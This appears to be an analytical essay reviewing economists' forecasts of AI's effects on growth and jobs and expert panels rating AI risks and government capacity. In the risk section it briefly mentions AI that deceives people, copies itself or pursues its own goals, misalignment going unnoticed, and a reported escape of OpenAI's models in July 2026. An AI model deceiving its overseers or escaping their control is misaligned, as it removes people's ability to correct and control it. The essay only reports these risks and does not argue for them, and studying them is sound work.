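The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain equals the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

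Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, compared with existing productivity growth of about 1 per cent a year. He multiplied the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can help with by how much AI saves on them, taking both numbers from existing studies. For example, if AI made tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP 13 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.13, or 0.65 per cent. He thinks even his estimate may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

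The formula gives a small answer unless both numbers are large. To raise productivity by 10 per cent in a decade, AI would have to affect half the economy and cut costs there by a fifth. Other economists have made similar calculations with more generous assumptions. According to a review by Karger and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks companies can profitably automate and how widely they adopt the technology. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points, and warned that sectors with little use for AI could limit the overall gain. For example, if software becomes almost free, people will spend more of their income on services such as nursing and haircuts, where productivity hardly rises.

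*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, objects mainly that Acemoglu counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up research, where a discovery can raise productivity across the whole economy. The critique suggests that productivity growth could double with a fairly mild change, in which more fields of science came to rely on computing power.

The models with the fastest growth also depend on research. In an ordinary growth model, output depends on workers, on capital such as machines and buildings, and on ideas. A firm that keeps buying machines for the same number of workers gains less from each new one, so investment alone cannot keep growth high for ever. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the number of workers no longer limits growth in this way, because an economy can use its output to build more AI.

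In a hypothetical economy, machines do all the work, and every $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year. The owners reinvest a quarter of that, or $10, and $5 worth of machines wear out, so the stock of machines and output both grow by 5 per cent a year. If the machines also do research, and their discoveries double what every machine can produce, the same $100 of machines produces $80, the owners reinvest $20, and growth rises to 15 per cent. Another doubling takes it to 35 per cent. Each doubling permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in an economy that still needs human workers it would make people richer without doing so. Because a larger stock of machines can also do more research, each doubling may arrive sooner than the one before, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

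Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023. In some of them growth is hyperbolic, meaning that modeled output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, so something outside the model would have to slow growth, and economists disagree about what would slow it and when.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three reasons to think growth could speed up about tenfold. First, the number of AI workers can increase as the economy grows, whereas human populations no longer do this. Second, that number could rise very quickly. Third, if automation happens within a few years, all its gains arrive in that short time. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI, and conclude that none rules out explosive growth but that nobody should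 be highly confident of it. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Runaway growth requires AI to do practically everything, including the work that is hardest to automate. Suppose AI does nine tenths of all tasks for free, but every product still needs the remaining tenth, which only people can do. Workers would all move to those tasks, and output could rise tenfold. That would be an enormous gain, but output would then stop rising until people got better at the remaining work.

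*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, gets very different results from a single model. In its "modest" scenario, AI does 4 per cent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In its "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double the economy in five years. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Both scenarios use the same equations, so which result to expect depends on how much work AI will do.

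### The forecasts of March 2026

Karger and colleagues asked for that judgement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in industry and 25 in policy.

All respondents first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and complete half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all programming jobs that take five days, robotic taxis can drive wherever people can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and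 physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a job only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions covered only AI's abilities, so respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it.

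On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 per cent and the public gave it 18. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes four times, once taking everything into account and once for each scenario. These were the economists' median answers overall and for rapid progress:

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
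|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

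The economists' overall forecast puts growth near trend, whereas official forecasters expect it to slow as the population ages. Of nine other forecasts for the late 2020s, eight put growth at about 2 per cent, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put it at 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. Compared with those forecasts, the economists expected a substantial boost from AI, large enough to offset most or all of the slowdown.

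Even the outcomes forecast for rapid progress have precedents. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 per cent between 1992 and 2001. Fewer than 60 per cent of adults were in the labour force in the 1960s, before women entered paid work in large numbers, and the richest tenth last held 80 per cent of wealth in 1939. No group's forecast came close to the growth of around 30 per cent a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

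Small differences in growth add up, and at the rates economists gave for rapid progress, the economy of 2050 would be a quarter larger than in their overall forecast. They also expected the typical household to have a higher real income, $100,000 compared with about $93,000, but fewer people to work. Labour force participation, which was 62 per cent in early 2026, falls by 7 points with rapid progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress. Karger and colleagues use the difference of 4.2 points to estimate how much of the fall AI would cause. Applied to about 270 million adults, it comes to roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. Most of these people would not be counted as unemployed, because official statistics include only those looking for work. Even with rapid progress, economists put unemployment in 2050 at 6 per cent, while AI experts put it at 8 per cent.

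The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. For the main outcomes, each respondent also gave a range, with a 10 per cent chance that the truth would fall below it and a 10 per cent chance that it would fall above. For growth around 2030, the economists' typical range ran from 1.0 to 4.0 per cent overall and from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent with rapid progress. For 2050 with rapid progress, it ran from 1 to 7 per cent for growth and from 45.5 to 61 per cent for labour force participation. If participation fell to 45.5 per cent, about 45 million fewer Americans would be in the labour force than at today's rate, and a government that had prepared only for the median forecast of 55 per cent would be badly unprepared.

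It is still odd that economists expected growth of only 3.3 per cent even if machines could beat people at most tasks at the same cost. In their written comments, they mainly cited slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise. Some also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, social unrest or existential risk. Consistent with slow adoption, they expected people to use generative AI in only 24 per cent of working hours in 2030, even with rapid progress. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work by then, so much of the gap between 3.3 and 15 per cent growth comes from different assumptions about use.

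Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By 2050, companies would have had twenty years to adopt machines that were already as cheap as workers, and presumably better ones too. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures on their screens. Some may also have found the rapid scenario too hard to believe to reason from it fully. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts were more willing to reason from it. They expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle, and some wondered whether American GDP would still mean much in such a world.

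### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI testing organisation METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and hardly at all about what better AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are.

Karger and colleagues first fitted two probability curves to each person's low, middle and high figures, one for the overall forecast and one for rapid progress. Respondents had given only a middle figure for slow and for moderate progress, so the researchers used the two curves and each person's probability of rapid progress to work out the implied average and spread in those cases. They then pooled everyone's curves and calculated how much of the total variance came from each source.

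Their paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance, and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 per cent chance, and expects growth of 6 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it. Both allow for some error around these figures.

Assuming that A and B agree about the effects of AI progress isolates their disagreement about its pace. Pooling their forecasts gives growth of 7.6 per cent with rapid progress and 2.24 per cent without it. The first figure is closer to A's forecast because A thinks rapid progress is more likely. With these shared figures, A's 40 per cent chance of rapid progress implies average growth of about 4.4 per cent, and B's 10 per cent chance implies about 2.8 per cent. The variance of these two averages is 0.65.

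To isolate their disagreement about effects, compare their forecasts for the same pace of progress. They differ by 2 points if progress is rapid and by 0.4 points if it is not, and after weighting by probability these differences have a variance of 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, so disagreement about pace accounts for 11 per cent and disagreement about effects for 3 per cent. The remaining 86 per cent is uncertainty that A and B each admit to. Cunningham would be right about this pair, but the real economists were very different:

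| Source of variance | A and B | Economists: growth in 2030 | Economists: growth in 2050 | Economists: participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about AI's pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about the outcome at a given pace | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI's pace | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

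Economists disagree about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The disagreement hardly shows up in the table because most of them think the pace of AI makes little difference to growth. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0 per cent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives about 2.5 per cent. If an economist with those views raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent and cut the other two in proportion, the weighted forecast would rise only to 2.8 per cent. That rise is much smaller than the spread in forecasts for growth with rapid progress, where the middle half of economists ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

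In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the questionnaire. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the median in the main study, but the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5 per cent in both. The panel's computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely, at 15 per cent, but expected growth of 5 per cent if it happened, compared with 3 per cent among the panel's economists.

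Karger and colleagues discuss two limits of the method. When reading about rapid progress, one respondent may have pictured AI that barely meets the description and another AI that goes far beyond it. The sample may also have missed people in the industry with the most extreme expectations, and Cunningham's claim could be true of a debate that includes them. The forecasts for 2050 have a further problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If two economists both assume rapid progress until then but disagree about the next twenty years of AI progress, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics. The result is more convincing for 2030, where disagreement about effects still contributes about fifty times as much to the variance as disagreement about pace.

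Growth forecasts differ less between professions than within them, at least in the near term. Assuming rapid AI progress, the groups' median forecasts for 2030 ranged from 3.3 to 3.7 per cent, while the middle half of AI experts' forecasts ranged from 3 to 6 per cent. The medians for 2050 were further apart, at 5.3 per cent for AI experts and 3.5 per cent for economists. Even so, it is hard to predict what a forecaster expects from knowing only that they are an economist or work for an AI company.

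### What economists want governments to do

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Economists most favoured retraining, which 72 per cent supported. The policy would give displaced workers in high-risk industries up to $25,000 a year for two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive provide some evidence that such programmes work. They found that an American scheme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade shortens unemployment by more than three months and raises total earnings by over $18,000. But those workers could move into other jobs that still needed people, and several economists in Karger's study feared that rapid automation would overwhelm any retraining programme.

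Fourteen per cent of economists and 57 per cent of the public supported a job guarantee, which would offer a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wanted one. The gap was smaller for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which 37 per cent of economists and 48 per cent of the public supported.

Economists and the public made similar economic forecasts, so different expectations about AI cannot explain the gap in their support for a job guarantee. Economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, by 2 points with rapid progress, compared with 1 point for retraining. They must object to something else, such as its cost or the kind of jobs it would create. The question did not specify a pace of progress, so most economists were probably assuming that AI would change the economy slowly. Their preference for limited measures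 is reasonable in that case, and Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends a similar approach on the grounds that AI will affect some workers much more than others. But this preference is weak evidence of what economists would support if tens of millions of people left the labour force.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation in a four-sentence statement. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

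The signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention possible risks, including large-scale job displacement, and possible gains in living standards. They say that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

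Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right among the signatories. Other Nobel laureates who signed include Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs sorts commentators into the excited, the patient and the alarmed. It places Acemoglu among the patient and Korinek, who also signed, among the alarmed.

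They could do so because the first three sentences describe only what "may" or "could" happen and, like the 2023 statement on extinction, give no probability. The fourth sentence uses "must" but names no tax, law or programme, so supporters and opponents of a job guarantee can both agree with its call for better institutions. Axios reports that the organisers won broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague". Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reads it as the profession admitting that it does not know what is coming. On that reading, the signatures are good evidence that economists take the possibility of a large upheaval seriously, but not that they expect one.

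The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign because of this vagueness. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) worries that the organisers might later publish specific proposals and that the public would associate him with them. He also thinks the text is less neutral than it looks. Acemoglu has said that he helped to revise it and would not have signed the original version, and Smith guesses that the words about steering AI were Acemoglu's condition for signing. Acemoglu has argued for over a decade that companies should design technology to help workers instead of replacing them.

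Smith thinks that goal is impossible to pursue. James Watt could not have known in 1765 whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists shortly before their hiring and pay boomed. Smith argues that if inventors can't tell which technologies will help workers, a panel of experts can't either. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution similarly objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

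This is a strong argument against having officials pick which inventions to encourage, but governments can also influence technology by changing what it costs. Karger and colleagues cite work by Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, who argue that tax systems favour machines over people because companies can deduct spending on automation while governments tax wages. A government could remove that advantage without predicting what any machine will do. Smith's complaint about the missing details is harder to answer, since nobody can tell from the statement whether its signatories want a change in taxes or a panel of experts.

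Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, signed the statement but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it was too weak because it sets out no principle for governments to follow. He wanted it to say that companies can choose how to design AI and should design it to support workers, an idea Smith thought the text already leaned too far towards. A version specific enough to satisfy either of them would probably have lost many of its signatures.

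### Did economists change their minds?

A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). All 16 could have signed the statement without changing their answers, because it concerns what might happen rather than what they expect to happen. Even large-scale displacement could leave the total number of jobs unchanged if as many new ones appeared elsewhere.

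Economists remain divided in polls that ask for predictions. In mid-2026, 52 per cent of economists on an Indeed Hiring Lab panel expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment over the following year, while 35 per cent expected a gain. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) still described experts as uncertain in August.

Acemoglu told Guggenheim that the improvement in AI agents in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do half of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, as Anthropic's chief executive had suggested, but he was now sure that it could do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and said that the disruption "would be huge". This is consistent with his formula. If AI did a tenth of the economy's tasks 13 per cent more cheaply, productivity would rise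 by 1.3 per cent in ten years, which is about twice his published limit but still very little. He can expect serious harm alongside such modest growth because a worker replaced by a machine loses the whole job, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper.

He was not alone in becoming more worried. In April, the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reported a "subtle change" among economists, most of whom still saw little sign of disruption but had begun to take the possibility seriously. Employment figures gave them no strong reason to do so. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, concludes that AI has probably had a small effect on overall employment, though it may be partly responsible for a hard job market for new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers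 aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. Lichtenberg reports an analysis by the economist Torsten Slok, who found that five measures of exposure differ most for the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

Economists seem to have become more worried mainly because AI improved. The statement required agreement only that upheaval is possible, which made the shift look larger than it was. Nobody has asked the same economists the same question before and after spring 2026, so the size of the shift is unknown. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing. But his team warns that other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and its scenarios don't differ sharply until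 close to 2030.

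## Policy and risk specialists: serious dangers, weak government

In the autumn of 2025, as economists began forecasting near-normal growth for 2030, a panel of AI risk specialists was much more alarmed. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 per cent. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

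Both groups could be right. AI could cause a loss of $100 billion and barely affect growth, because that is about a third of 1 per cent of what the United States produces in a year.

The specialists thought AI developers and governments should do the most to prevent such harm. Foreign policy experts who answered a separate survey in spring 2026 had little confidence that governments would keep up.

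### How the Delphi panel worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts from 37 countries. They emailed a list of conference attendees, publication authors and professional referrals, and asked members to nominate colleagues. They also opened a public form for volunteers and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited by email or nomination, 163 (20 per cent) took part. The remaining two fifths of the panel apparently came through the form and the networks, for which no response rate can be calculated.

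About 69 per cent of panel members who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Only 12 worked in government and 9 at frontier AI companies, so most members study AI policy or risk rather than make decisions about it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's page of results, adds that the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. Nearly 80 per cent of members were based in North America or Europe.

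The team took its list of risks from an existing catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. The categories range from discrimination and toxic content to environmental damage and AI that pursues its own goals. Members rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

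For each risk, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale described each level in ten ways, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
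| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight covered infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democracy and privacy. A member who thought a risk would probably kill dozens of people, but might kill millions, could put 80 points on "substantial" and 20 on "catastrophic".

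Members did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would take no further measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would make sensible and cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). Of the 272 members, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds, and some changed their minds. One raised education from minimally to highly vulnerable to the risks of many AI agents interacting, after reading what others had written.

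### The dangers they rated highest

The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
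| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example by writing malware or designing a pathogen. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do such things, deceive people or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

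The order of the five means very little, since their severity scores differ by only 0.05. The five also exclude AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that many safety researchers would put near the top. Members gave it about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information, but its average severity was lower. Other risks at 10 per cent or more included governance failure (about 14 per cent), environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

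The intervals show only how much each average might have changed if the team had drawn different members from the same pool, not how wrong the whole pool might be. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The percentages are also means, so a few very high estimates can raise them.

Members expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce every risk, but they still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent. Power centralisation was at 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent. One member called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also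 best placed to profit from it.

Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 17 to 7 per cent, even though Saeri and colleagues argue that competition keeps companies from taking precautions. The scenario told members to assume that organisations and governments do make an effort, so they had to judge how well that effort would work rather than whether a race would prevent it.

They also had to decide what the effort would involve. One member included slower AI progress and compulsory security measures at AI companies, while another assumed only low-cost steps. The 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore an average over many imagined policies, and a government can't use it to predict what any particular law would achieve.

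### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel agreed most about who would be harmed and who should prevent the harm. For nearly every risk, members rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable. They rated the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as minimally vulnerable to most risks. Developers were in between, because lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage can hurt them even when their products mainly harm other people.

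When members rated responsibility, the order was very different. They typically gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, including governments, regulators and standards organisations. They gave the affected public 2 or 3. One member compared AI to social media, where users share false stories but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". Of 14 economic sectors, members thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed.

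Saeri and colleagues applied their strict consensus rule to these ratings. Among other things, the rule requires more than 60 per cent of answers to fall exactly on the median, though their supplement gives the figure as 50 per cent. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the rule, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that difference comes from the rule. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, at least half the members must have chosen 5, which is close to the required 60 per cent. A median of 3 doesn't require half of them to have chosen 3. The agreement about who is most exposed is real, because the rule also required nine members in ten to choose 4 or 5. But the panel was probably less divided over the middle of the scale than the 14 per cent suggests.

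Saeri and colleagues point out that the people most at risk from a technology often do not control it. Airline passengers also depend on manufacturers and regulators, but compulsory standards and liability give manufacturers strong reasons to protect passengers. AI has few equivalents. A developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the full burden, even though everyone benefits. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, concludes in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that laws and treaties may become necessary.

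The panel did not make that argument, though it is a reasonable one. The researchers never asked members which measures would work, what they would cost or whether they would have side effects. Members said governments bear much of the responsibility, but someone with that view could want strict licensing, liability rules or simply better-funded regulators.

### Where the panel divided

All 272 panel members could also choose up to three risks that worried them most, including ones outside their own field. No risk drew a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), loss of consensus reality (21.6) and dangerous capabilities (21.6).

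Members agreed more than this suggests. If they had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each risk, and the leading one got more than twice that. The list also separates closely related worries, as the 51 categories in the London survey of AI researchers did. Three members who all feared that people would no longer know what to believe might have split between false information, disinformation and loss of consensus reality.

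Members disagreed more about severity. Most expected at least substantial harm from most risks, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. Their estimates varied more for risks with no history to learn from, such as misaligned AI and power centralisation, than for risks like cybercrime, where past losses offer some guide.

The panel's members disagreed widely about misaligned AI. One expected that by 2030 AI could do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. This member thought misalignment could easily go unnoticed and called catastrophe "quite likely" unless further measures were taken. Another doubted that any existing system was advanced enough to form its own goals. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is relevant to this dispute, but it happened eight months after the panel finished.

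Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement over vulnerability as largely about facts and the disagreement over responsibility as largely about values. If two members differ on how exposed hospitals are to AI failures, better data on how hospitals use AI could in principle settle the matter. But suppose AI agents belonging to several companies interact on rented computers and cause a financial loss. Whether the owner of the computers should share the blame depends on how much responsibility one assigns to distant causes, a question that data cannot settle.

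The distinction is useful to governments, which can fund research to resolve a factual dispute but have to make a political choice when people disagree about values. The panel's scores do not fully separate the two, because the team defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Obligation is a matter of values, but researchers can investigate what a company is able to do and how far its actions contribute to a harm.

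In their comments, members disagreed about both facts and values. One thought the rest of the panel had misunderstood what developers can technically do about the pollution of public information. Another argued that chatbot makers owe nothing to call-centre workers who lose their jobs, just as solar-cell makers owe nothing to coal miners. That is a claim about values, so more evidence about call centres would not change it. Because each member gave a single score for responsibility, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was about facts and how much was about values.

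Some members disagreed mainly about what words meant. One gave governments a low score for responsibility on fraud and scams, arguing that regulators are no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes, but still wanted governments to hold the responsible companies to account. Another said users are not vulnerable to attacks on AI systems because attackers target developers, but accepted that users often suffer the consequences. These misunderstandings lasted even after members had read one another's reasons, though a Delphi study should reduce them.

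### How far to trust the percentages

The panel probably overstates how worried AI specialists are in general. People who sign up for a study of AI risk are likely to be more concerned than those who don't. Members also rated only their own specialities, and people are more likely to specialise in a danger they think is serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that experts in a subject tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Panels that used stricter definitions of catastrophe gave much lower figures.

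The ranking of risks is more trustworthy than the percentages. The 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks may all have exaggerated the danger, but the whole panel also chose it most often as a top concern. Power centralisation and dangerous capabilities also ranked near the top, both by severity and among the panel's concerns. Overreliance on AI, by contrast, ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth by severity, so the people who claimed to know about it were, if anything, less alarmed than the others.

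A larger problem is that the scale treats very different harms as equal. Catastrophic harm includes the death of over 1 million people, a financial loss of $100 billion and "authoritarian lock-in", in which a dictatorship becomes permanent. Saeri and colleagues accept that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. One member pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe on the scale even if society as a whole were flourishing.

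The same member asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". The team created this gap after a trial run by raising the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion, because some existing risks cause that much damage every year.

The new threshold only partly solved the problem, because people could read it in two ways. In comments on fraud, cyberattacks and misinformation, one or more members treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. According to one comment, AI-assisted financial scams have already passed that level. On this reading, millions of ordinary crimes can add up to a catastrophe, and for some risks it has already begun. Other members were clearly thinking of a single disaster, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. The averages combine both readings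 in unknown proportions.

It is also unclear how much harm AI would add. When Slattery announced the results online in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause, not just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks at all, but only become part of risks that already existed. Criminals, for example, were stealing large sums long before they used chatbots, and many would have continued without them.

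A panel member raised a similar difficulty with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. The harm looks smaller if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients could not afford. Saeri and colleagues did not tell panel members what to compare AI with.

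MIT Sloan warns against combining the percentages into one overall figure, because the categories overlap and the risks affect one another. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the resulting deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If all 18 described the same possible event, the chance would be 10 per cent. The team did not ask members how the risks were connected, so its results do not show where between those figures the true chance lies.

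### What foreign policy experts expect of governments

The Delphi panel gave governments much of the responsibility for preventing these harms. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked its members and foreign policy institutes in other countries how well governments were likely to do. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026.

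Of the respondents who described themselves, 73 per cent claimed good or deep knowledge of international relations, while 39 per cent claimed the same for technical developments in AI. About 84 per cent were based in North America, and 41 per cent were at least 65 years old. Brandt and Segal do not say how many people they invited, and they present the results as the expectations of these experts only.

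More than 80 per cent of respondents expected international AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had them answer on a slider. It ran from "fully coherent", where all major countries follow common rules with ways of enforcing them, to "fully fragmented", where each major country has its own competing framework. To get the 80 per cent figure, Brandt and Segal counted everyone on the fragmented side of the midpoint.

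A large majority of respondents answered below the midpoint of a scale where 100 means full coherence. That is unsurprising, since governments have rarely met such a demanding standard for any technology, but the median answer was 29, well below the midpoint.

Fragmented rules can still be strict. If the European Union, China and the United States each regulated AI strictly but differently, companies would still face firm limits. A separate question about domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, provides better evidence of weakness. Only 5 per cent of respondents expected these institutions to be keeping pace with AI in 2035.

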